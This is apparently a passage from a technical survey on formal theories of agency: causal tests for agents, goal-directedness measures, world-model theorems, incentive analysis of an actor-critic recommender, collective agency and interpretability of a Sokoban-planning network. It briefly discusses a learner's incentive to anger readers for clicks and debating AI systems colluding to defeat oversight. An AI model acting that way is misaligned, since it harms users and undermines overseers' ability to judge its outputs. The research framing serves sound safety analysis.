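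They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change. They see this as an insight rather than a drawback, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

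This is a problem for applying a theorem about agents to deployed weights. Suppose developers train a network in the mouse's place with the cheese usually on the right, and it learns to go right every time. They freeze the weights, and later the cheese moves to the left. The network still goes right and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A theorem about agents that choose the best action whatever the cheese probability would wrongly predict that the network goes left and succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

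The theorem is still informative about the training process. It predicts that training with the cheese on the left would have produced a network that goes left. This helps in choosing a training environment, but not in predicting what the existing weights will do in a new situation. Even the prediction about training takes a lot of compute to test, because each change to a mechanism requires another training run.

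A network with frozen weights can still adapt if it takes in enough information about its environment. Suppose that before each choice the network reads a record of the last 20 rounds, including where it tried to go, where it landed and where the cheese was. It may choose differently after reading a different record. We can then treat reading the record as learning, and what the network does next as following a decision rule it has just learned.

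The experiments on the mouse can now be run on the network without retraining it. The experimenter changes the cheese probability throughout the record and checks whether the network's choice flips, then does the same with the ice. They then supply records in which the cheese no longer depends on where the network lands, and check that the ice no longer affects the choice. A network that passes qualifies as an agent relative to these variables. Language models that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from the text they are given are natural candidates for this test.

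Reacting to the environment is not enough, because a network can do that without adapting to a change in what its actions do. Suppose a network observes where the cheese is and always chooses to move towards it. Its choice changes when the cheese moves, but its rule stays the same. On ice that sends it the wrong way three times out of four, it still chooses to move towards the cheese and succeeds only 25 per cent of the time, although choosing the opposite direction would succeed 75 per cent of the time.

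A bridging premise about a deployed network should therefore specify what counts as the decision rule, what should change it, and which changes in the environment the network has to adapt to. A network might adapt when the cheese moves but not when the ice gets worse.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom helped write this definition, criticise it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* because someone has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms, and because the result is only a yes or no. They propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a number that measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain utility than by supposing that it acts at random.

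To make such a prediction, one needs a model of how an imperfect agent with that utility would behave. For each level of performance, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option *d* with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]},$$

where the exponent contains the expected utility of *d* and a parameter β that stands for how rational the agent is. If β is 0, the policy is completely random. As β grows it approaches the best policy, and if β is negative it favours bad options. The measure uses whichever β predicts the observed behaviour best. With *k* options, the score is

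$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D)-\log\tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

where π_β(*D*) is the probability that the model gave to the option the system actually chose.

In the paper's example, there is no ice and the mouse can tell where the cheese is. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, which makes going towards the cheese four times as likely as going away from it. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

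Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and the score is 0 for any outcome that the system cannot affect. If the utility is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. Policies that made more random moves scored lower. Perfect policies for easier goals also scored lower when measured against those goals, because doing well at something easy is weaker evidence of trying.

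But the score can be high for a system that doesn't adapt at all. The clockwork toy always rolls right on the icy floor. While the cheese is mostly on the right, that is the best possible move every time, so the toy's score is 0.69. When the cheese moves to the left, rolling right becomes the worst possible move, but the score is still 0.69, because the measure counts consistently avoiding a goal as no less goal-directed than consistently pursuing it. (MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.69 in the second case.) By the earlier definition, the toy is not an agent in either case.

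MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only situations in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that interventions like those in the earlier definition could separate true goals from ones that just happen to fit the observed behaviour. They also warn that with a flexible enough class of utilities, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. They thought working out the algorithm inside a network might give more reliable answers, but in 2024 they considered behavioural measures more practical.

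The two approaches are useful for different theorems. If a theorem requires an agent to be only roughly rational in familiar conditions, a graded score can help check that premise. But a high score doesn't support a theorem about how an agent responds when its environment changes.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Some theorems avoid these problems because they require only that a system succeeds at its goals. For example, the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that on every goal of up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Each sub-goal specifies a state or an action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually.

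The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities must stay constant. The agent must see the state and choose deterministically. Its weights can be frozen, because only the goal varies, not the environment.

To see how the extraction works on the icy floor, suppose the mouse can walk back to the middle after each move. We want to use its choices to find the probability that it lands on the right when it tries to go right, which is actually 0.75. We offer the mouse a choice between two goals, both of which require it to try going right ten times from the middle. It achieves the first if it lands on the right at most *r* times, and the second if it lands there more than *r* times. Each goal also prescribes a different first move, so we can tell from that move which goal the mouse chose.

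| *r* | Chance of at most *r* landings | Chance of more than *r* | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | at most 8 |

As *r* increases, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first at *r* = 8, which suggests a probability of about 8/10. With 100 attempts it would switch at 75, which gives 0.75. An imperfect agent with δ = 0.2 may choose the worse goal only if its chance of success is at least 80 per cent of the better goal's. In the table this is true only at *r* = 7, so the agent has to switch at 7 or 8. More attempts make the estimate more precise but require longer goals.

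The theorem's error bound is weak for rare events. With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2, the bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is about 0.022, more than twice the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not have learned such transitions. An agent that satisfies the theorem's premise could therefore have a world model that leaves out a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that are optimal only at goals for the next step. We can't narrow down the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. For example, if the original mouse goes right, we learn only that (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) is not negative, and without knowing *q* we can't rule out any value of *p*. So the mouse can be an agent according to the adaptation test even though its choice in any one environment reveals almost nothing about the ice.

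### What it would take to check the premise

To check the premise directly, a tester needs to know the best achievable success rate for each goal, and calculating it requires the environment's transition probabilities. These are the same probabilities that the theorem lets the tester extract from the agent. A full check therefore makes sense mainly in a simulator or another environment the tester already understands.

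The number of goals is another obstacle. Even if we ignore the choice between "now", "next" and "eventually", the three squares and two actions allow 4,096 sequences of two sub-goals. A goal can be a choice among any set of these sequences, so there are about 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ goals, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Measuring the success rate for each goal to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 runs. "Eventually" goals also have no deadline, so a run that hasn't succeeded yet can't be counted as a failure.

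The proof uses only *n* goals for each transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that testing choices between two sequences is enough. This cuts the number of two-step goals in the grid to roughly 17 million, and the error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer. The paper's extension to agents that choose at random is helpful because language models usually sample their outputs, but it requires δ to be less than 1/2. If δ is 1/2, an agent can satisfy the premise on every either-or goal by tossing a coin, so its choices provide no information.

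In the extension to agents that see only part of their environment, the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

When the environment is known, it is easier to run the extraction and compare the estimates with the true probabilities than to check the premise. In the experiments by Richens and colleagues, every agent violated the premise, yet the average error still fell roughly as 1/√*n*. Such a test supports a claim about the agents tested, but on the basis of the experiment rather than the theorem.

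### Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure

The world-model theorem does not show how an agent works inside. The good regulator theorem of 1970 seems to show more, because it is often summed up as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that the regulator acts deterministically, and that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would qualify.

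Two results from 2026 reveal more about an agent's internal structure by constraining what its memory has to distinguish. Nayebi considers agents that bet on the outcomes of their actions. If such an agent rarely chooses a clearly worse bet, its memory must distinguish histories that call for different bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no description of their task and see only their own history, so anything they know about the world has to be in their memory. Neither result shows that the agent uses its memory to plan.

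In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked the general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a page on the forum LessWrong, notes that the structure usually includes some kind of search. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) divides this structure into a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

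A giant lookup table is the standard counterexample. For the network that reads a record of 20 rounds, each round has eight possible records (two choices, two landing squares and two places for the cheese), so there are 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories. A table that listed the best choice for each history would pass all the adaptation experiments, although it contains no estimate of the ice or the cheese and does no planning.

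One reply is that something must have worked out the 10¹⁸ entries, so the agent-like structure is in the table's history. By the same reasoning, the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. This reply doesn't help someone who needs to know what is inside the deployed system.

Altair mainly proposes limiting the length of the program. A table grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while a program that estimates the probabilities and compares the options stays short. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* adds that a table keeps growing even if its entries are compressed as efficiently as possible. Another option is to test the system in environments that the table doesn't cover. Altair hopes for a theorem that takes a model's size, running time and performance and gives the minimum amount of agent structure it must have, but would be just as interested in a disproof. No one has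 stated even a conjecture yet, because "amount of agent structure" is still undefined.

A limit on length would exclude the table but not every shortcut. Suppose a mouse repeats its last choice if it got the cheese and switches if it didn't. This rule fits on one line and requires a memory of only one round, but it lets the mouse adapt. When going right succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the mouse goes right in 70 per cent of rounds and gets the cheese in 58 per cent. If the cheese moves, the mouse soon goes left in 70 per cent of rounds.

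Requiring a success rate above 58 per cent would exclude this mouse, but not one that counts how often each direction has succeeded. The counting mouse can get close to 70 per cent, also without separate estimates of the ice and the cheese. Distinguishing it from a mouse with separate estimates requires intervening on their internal states. In a mouse with separate estimates, replacing the ice estimate with one copied from a run on very slippery ice should reverse the choice without changing the cheese estimate, whereas the counting mouse has no ice estimate to replace.

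## An actor–critic learner: checking which agent model an incentive theorem needs

The same system can fit more than one agent model, and a theorem about agents can give opposite answers depending on which model it is applied to. This happens with the actor–critic learner, a standard design in reinforcement learning. Its two parts learn together. The critic predicts the reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions.

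Suppose an actor–critic learner shows a reader either a calm article or a provocative one. The reader becomes angry with probability 0.2 after the calm article and 0.9 after the provocative one. An angry reader clicks on another article with probability 0.8, and a reader who is not angry does so with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the calm article and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 for the provocative one.

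Kenton and colleagues model a learner of this kind, which acts only once, with six variables:

- the action *A*, here the choice of article;
- the state *S* that results, here whether the reader is angry;
- the reward *R*;
- the critic's output *Q*, a table with one predicted reward for each action;
- the actor's utility *Y* = *Q*(*A*), the prediction for the action it chose;
- the critic's utility *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the prediction equals the reward.

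The actor's utility is the predicted reward, even if the prediction is wrong. The critic's utility depends on accuracy, so it gains no more from correctly predicting a click than from correctly predicting no click. Neither part therefore maximises reward itself. Yet an accurate critic's table is (0.24, 0.73), and the actor picks the provocative article because its predicted reward, 0.73, is larger. This raises the question of whether the learner has an incentive to make its readers angry.

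### A criterion for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies such questions with causal influence diagrams, which are causal games with a single agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops the general framework for several agents. The standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, where every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

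An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if it can influence its utility through *X*. To check this, take an optimal decision and suppose that *X* alone behaves as if the agent had decided differently. If the expected utility changes, the agent has the incentive.

In a diagram with a single decision *D* and a utility *U*, an incentive on *X* is possible if and only if a directed path leads from *D* through *X* to *U*. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change *X* or *X* cannot change the utility. If there is a path, one can always choose rules for the variables that copy the decision along it into the utility, which creates the incentive.

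A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the diagram leaves out the numbers. If angry readers clicked as often as others, the learner would gain nothing from their anger. An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains that intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

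### Two parts without the incentive and a whole with it

In the actor–critic graph, the action affects the state, the state affects the reward, and the reward affects the critic's utility. The action and the critic's table both affect the prediction *Y*, which also feeds into the critic's utility. The criterion gives these results:

| Who counts as the agent | Decision | Utility | Path from decision to utility | Incentive on the state? |
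|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | *A* | *Y* | *A* → *Y* | No |
| Critic | *Q* | *W* | *Q* → *Y* → *W* | No |
| The whole learner | *A* | *R* | *A* → *S* → *R* | Possible |

The actor can change the reader's mood, but only the critic's utility depends on that mood, and the critic's table cannot change it within a round.

The actor follows the critic's advice by adapting its decision rule to the critic's. It does not read the table before each choice, so the model has no arrow from *Q* to *A*. The dependence is instead between two of the mechanism variables from the mouse example. The criterion uses only the arrows between ordinary variables, so it does not capture this dependence.

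Kenton and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem privately in 2019. He questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of a reasonable-looking diagram in which only the critic was an agent. The diagram implies that the system does not try to influence the state or the reward, although in any practical sense it does. Kenton and colleagues reply that their experiments for finding agents would identify two agents here, so a criterion for one agent does not apply.

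This reply blocks the wrong conclusion, but it does not establish that the learner has the expected incentive. Kenton and colleagues also suggest the single-agent diagram as a coarser description of the same learner. That diagram does give the expected incentive, but they do not prove that it is a valid description.

Even with the right number of agents, a diagram can mislead. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommendation system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it has no incentive to change those opinions. In their diagram, no path leads from the recommendation through the changed opinions to the utility. Kenton and colleagues object that developers would usually fit the click predictions to data from past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system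 would then be adapting to how it influences people, even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues probably intended another way of making the predictions, but the diagram doesn't show which one is used. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule depends on other mechanisms.

### Causal abstraction for systems that adapt

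To apply the criterion to the whole learner, we need to show that the single-agent model describes the actor and critic together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does this by extending causal abstraction to mechanised causal models, which have extra variables for the model's causal rules.

The interventions now change rules, and the agents can adapt before anyone compares the results. As in a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The *value mappings*, together called τ, translate each group's values into a value of its high-level variable. For example, they could turn two agents' separate choices into one joint choice. The *intervention mappings*, together called ω, turn settings of a group's mechanisms into settings of the corresponding high-level mechanism, but they need not cover every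 setting.

Write *L̃* and *H̃* for the rules that determine the mechanisms in the low-level and high-level models. The high-level model is a *mechanised abstraction* of the low-level model if

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{S}(\tilde L;\,\tilde y)}\big(\tau(V)\big)=\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{S}(\tilde H;\,\omega(\tilde y))}\big(V^*\big)$$

for every intervention *ỹ* that ω covers, on any selection of the aligned mechanisms. *V* and *V** are the ordinary variables of the two models.

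To calculate the left side, we fix some low-level mechanisms as *ỹ* requires and let the others adapt. The set 𝒮 contains every solution, meaning every setting of the mechanisms in which all the remaining rules hold at once. If those rules are best responses, the solutions are Nash equilibria. Each solution determines a probability distribution over the ordinary variables, which τ translates into high-level terms. For the right side, we first translate the intervention and then solve the high-level model. Because a game can have several equilibria, each side is a set of distributions. The two sets must be equal, including when there is no intervention.

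The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of every high-level mechanism corresponds to some low-level intervention. Every situation the high-level model makes predictions about can then be created in the low-level system.

### Why the pair counts as one reward maximiser

Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities of state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The low-level model sets the critic's table to the true expected rewards,

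$$q_0=(1-s_0)\,r_0+s_0r_1,\qquad q_1=(1-s_1)\,r_0+s_1r_1,$$

and the actor chooses action 1 if *q*₀ ≤ *q*₁ and action 0 otherwise. The high-level model keeps only the action, the state and the reward. Its single agent chooses action 1 if

$$(1-s_0)\,r_0+s_0r_1\;\le\;(1-s_1)\,r_0+s_1r_1.$$

The mappings leave every value and setting as it is. The critic's table and the two utilities, *Y* and *W*, have no high-level counterparts.

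According to the paper's Proposition 17, this model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the pair, and its agent is a best responder whose utility is the reward. The main step of the proof substitutes the critic's formulas into the actor's rule, which gives the high-level rule. So whatever probabilities an experimenter sets for the state and the reward, the action is the same in both models, and so is the resulting distribution of states and rewards. The models also agree if the experimenter fixes the action directly. The abstraction is strong because the mechanisms have the same possible settings in both models. The agent is a best responder because, under the high-level rule, it takes whichever of the two actions has the larger expected reward.

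Suppose the two articles swap their effects, so that the calm one angers the reader with probability 0.9 and the provocative one with probability 0.2. The critic's table becomes (0.73, 0.24), and the actor switches to the calm article, as the single-agent model predicts.

The criterion now applies to the whole learner. With the original numbers, the provocative article has an expected reward of 0.73. If it affected the reader's mood as the calm article does, the expected reward would be only 0.24. The learner therefore has an incentive to make readers angry, although neither part has one in the two-agent model.

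Proposition 17 proves that two idealised models match, but it does not match either one to the activations of a trained network. In the models, the actor's mechanism is a single choice between 0 and 1 and the critic's is a pair of probabilities, whereas in a real learner both may be large neural networks. To apply the result to such a learner, someone would have to show that the critic's network predicts rewards accurately and that the actor's network chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

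The critic in the proof is right about both articles, but its squared error depends only on the article that the actor shows. Suppose the actor always shows the calm article and the critic's table is (0.24, 0.10). The critic cannot reduce its error, and switching articles would lower the click rate by the critic's estimates, so the pair stays at a click rate of 0.24. A real learner has to try both articles often enough to avoid this.

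The match also doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone overwrites its table with (0.9, 0.1), the actor chooses the calm article. The high-level model has no critic, so it has no corresponding intervention and makes no prediction.

Another limitation, which Jørgensen and colleagues note, is that their models describe equilibria and do not naturally capture the learning that leads to them. Agents that learn at the same time can cycle without ever settling. The single-agent model also fails for an actor that developers freeze after training, because, like the frozen network in the mouse's place, it no longer adapts.

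### When several agents make one

The actor and the critic form a collective agent despite having different utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of two agents that have the same utility but don't form a collective agent. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1. Two separate best responders can settle on either 1 and 1 or 0 and 0, because in both cases neither gains by switching alone. The low-level model therefore has two solutions and the single-agent model has one, so the sets of distributions differ and the abstraction fails.

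The result changes under *first mover rationality*, where each agent chooses assuming that the other will respond to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair.

The same kind of reasoning would stop the actor–critic pair from maximising reward. A critic that anticipated the actor's response could report the table (0.24, 0), and the actor would then show the calm article. Clicks are slightly easier to predict after the calm article, so the critic's expected squared error would fall from 0.197 to 0.182. A premise about a collective agent therefore has to specify how its members reason as well as their objectives.

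### Agents with nothing to gain

Jørgensen and colleagues count a variable as an agent, for a given utility and standard of rationality, if its rule is always a rational response to the other mechanisms. If the utility is constant, every rule is optimal, so every variable, even one describing a rock, counts as an agent that maximises that utility. Such a description never makes a false prediction because it is consistent with any behaviour.

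They therefore require a *non-trivial* agent to adapt. The variable must respond differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition, and the actor meets it by switching articles when their effects change.

However, non-triviality does not exclude constant utilities. An actor that always chose the article with the lower predicted reward would also adapt, so it would count as a non-trivial agent for a constant utility, even though that utility explains none of its choices. To be useful, a bridging premise therefore has to specify a utility that would make some responses irrational, and we have to check that the system avoids them.

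The condition is more useful for showing that something is *not* an agent, because a variable that never adapts fails it for every utility. Proposition 16 uses it to rule out agents that appear only at the higher level. Suppose the high-level model is a strong mechanised abstraction, and consider one of its variables. The variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. The low-level mechanisms that make it up are independent, meaning that each keeps the same setting whatever the other mechanisms do.
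2. The value mapping for the variable's direct causes preserves all their distinctions, so that different low-level values never become the same high-level value.

This can be proved by comparing any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a low-level intervention that produces it. The parts follow the same rules under both interventions, and the translation of their inputs loses no information. The high-level variable must therefore respond to its inputs in the same way in both settings, so it has not adapted.

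Without the second condition, a device could seem to change its policy when only the mix of its inputs has changed. For example, a device might always open a window at 30 degrees and always keep it closed at 25, while the high-level model calls both temperatures "warm". In a hot summer the rule appears to be "open the window when it is warm", and in a mild summer it appears to be "keep the window closed when it is warm".

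Proposition 16 does not apply to the actor–critic pair, because the actor's rule depends on the critic's. It could apply to a group of networks with frozen weights, if the modeller treats the function each network computes as its mechanism and the other conditions hold. But if the modeller counts reading a record of past rounds as learning, the mechanisms are not independent.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help with AI safety via debate, where AI systems argue against each other to help people judge the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded and acted as one agent with another goal. Proposition 16 gives no assurance about debaters that adapt to each other, which are the most likely to collude.

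### Treating countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also test approximate collective agency, in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much pollution *q* to produce. A citizen's utility is

$$a\,q-b\,q^2-d\,Q^2,$$

where *Q* is the total pollution of all the countries and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might. The low-level outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens.

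In the high-level model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form. In equilibrium, country *c* produces

$$q_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{2}-\delta_c\,Q,$$

where α_c describes its taste for pollution and δ_c its response to the total. Jørgensen and colleagues first estimate δ_c by changing the preferences of other countries' citizens only. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate the changes in citizens' preferences into five values of α_c. This network serves as the intervention mapping ω, and they test it on 500 new interventions.

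They compare three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. In median voting, each country adopts the median vote. In random dictator voting, one randomly chosen citizen per country decides. The baseline always predicts the outcome without intervention; for random dictator voting, this outcome is averaged over the draws. The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

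| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

For VCG voting, the country model is exact because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of the same form. The error of 0.062 therefore arises because the neural network learned the mapping imperfectly. The model is not guaranteed to be exact for median voting, but the error there is only 0.08 higher.

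The country model fails under random dictator voting because it has to make one prediction for all possible draws of the dictators, while the outcomes change with the draw. Once we know who the dictators are, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's preferences.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. Its success with median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks from the figures, because the equation above reproduces any five pollution levels if each α_c is set to 2(*q*_c + δ_c*Q*). The neural network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens as input and can assign each country any α_c, so it could fit countries that set their pollution by almost any fixed formula that is easy enough to learn.

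A stricter test would let each country's α_c depend only on its own citizens. If an intervention then affected only foreigners, the country's pollution would have to change linearly with the world total, with slope −δ_c. Jørgensen and colleagues use this line to estimate δ_c, with ten interventions for each country. Measuring how closely countries with median voting follow the line would give more direct evidence of whether they respond to one another as agents.

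## Networks that act: a Sokoban planner and language-model agents

The actor–critic proof concerns two idealised models, so it doesn't show that any trained network contains a plan, a value or a decision. Researchers have looked for these inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Each training level has 8 by 8 usable squares, four boxes and four targets. The reward is +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

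The network's design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure, and left it to ordinary reinforcement learning to produce whatever planning the game requires. The version that later researchers took apart has 1.29 million weights and works like this:

- It has three layers with 32 *channels* each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board.
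- Each layer updates its channels with *kernels*, small tables of weights that calculate a square's new number mainly from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board.
- The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. A final block then turns the channels into a move and a prediction of future reward.

The channels carry over from one move to the next, so the network could keep a plan in them, and its behaviour suggests that it does. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that forcing the network to idle for six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network also often walks in a circle near the start of a level, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The idle steps removed about 75 per cent of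 these early circles, so the network had apparently learned to walk them to gain time for computation.

### Reading the plan with probes

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form chains that link boxes to targets, and they become more accurate as the network computes for longer.

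To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box can. Without edits, the network chooses the short route. They then edited the activations so that the probe would decode "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of its levels, and the box in 56 to 81 per cent. Edits based on random probes succeeded in 4 to 34 per cent.

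In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on hard standard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 (F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100), and the box followed the edited direction 49.3 per cent of the time. The probe for the agent's own directions scored not much lower, at 72.3, but the agent followed the edits only 7.1 per cent of the time. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much control it gave.

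### Channels that hold paths

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines all 96 channels of the same network and finds that most can be interpreted without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, the number at a square is high if the agent will push a box right from there. Twenty channels hold future box moves, ten hold future agent moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

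Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the period from ten to fifty moves ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to leave the same square in different directions at different times. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the first push is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this classification by wiping the channels' memory at every step but letting the network recompute them from the current board. Wiping the path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

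### How the network extends and drops plans

Suppose a box stands in column 2 of a row and a target in column 6, with nothing in between. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the network finds this path as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets raise the box-right channel at columns 2 and 5.
2. A forward kernel copies the activation from column 2 to column 3, where the box would land. A backward kernel copies it from column 5 to column 4, because a push from there would bring the box to column 5. The two segments now meet.
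3. If there is an obstacle in the way, weaker kernels pass the activation to the channel for another direction, so the path turns.
4. Walls produce negative activations. If a path runs into one, the same extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along it and erase its last squares, which lets another route grow.
5. If two directions compete at the same square, each short-term channel subtracts from the others until only the strongest is left.

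So the kernels encode part of the game's rules: where a box ends up after each push. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

They also tested steps 4 and 5 by intervention. Across 512 levels, they looked for places where a plan collapsed next to a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This saved the plan in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where negative activations also come from competition between directions. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels through which the two directions compete left both routes active.

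Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers repair a failure. In large zigzag levels, the plan faded before it reached the target, and the network solved none wider than 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the channels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

### Editing channels and editing along probes

In a further test on 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues edited different parts of the network to change the action it took. An edit counted as successful if it worked for any of the alternative actions.

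| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The first two scores are weak evidence about planning, because these channels hold only the network's next move. The agent-path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

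The probes scored lower because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it. Suppose channels A and B both rise before a push to the right, but only A affects what happens next. A probe trained to predict pushes may give both a weight of 1. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 2 then adds 1 to each channel, so half the edit is wasted on B. Editing A directly would have raised it by the full 2. In the table, editing channels directly worked more than twice as well as using the probes for agent moves, but the difference for box moves is small and the error margins overlap.

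None of these scores is an interchange intervention accuracy, because the researchers inserted values they chose themselves instead of copying them from another run. They also adjusted the strength of the probe edits to get the largest effect.

### A value that ignores the length of the plan

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing how good each plan was and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans by value. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the strength of the path channels represents a plan's value. Targets raise this strength, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the stronger path.

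The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the path channels make no deduction for length. The network usually takes short paths anyway, because the kernels extend every path at about the same speed and the shorter one tends to connect first.

To separate the effect of a route's length from that of how quickly the network completes it, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two routes from the box to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The result comes from a single constructed level, but it is what one would expect from the kernels.

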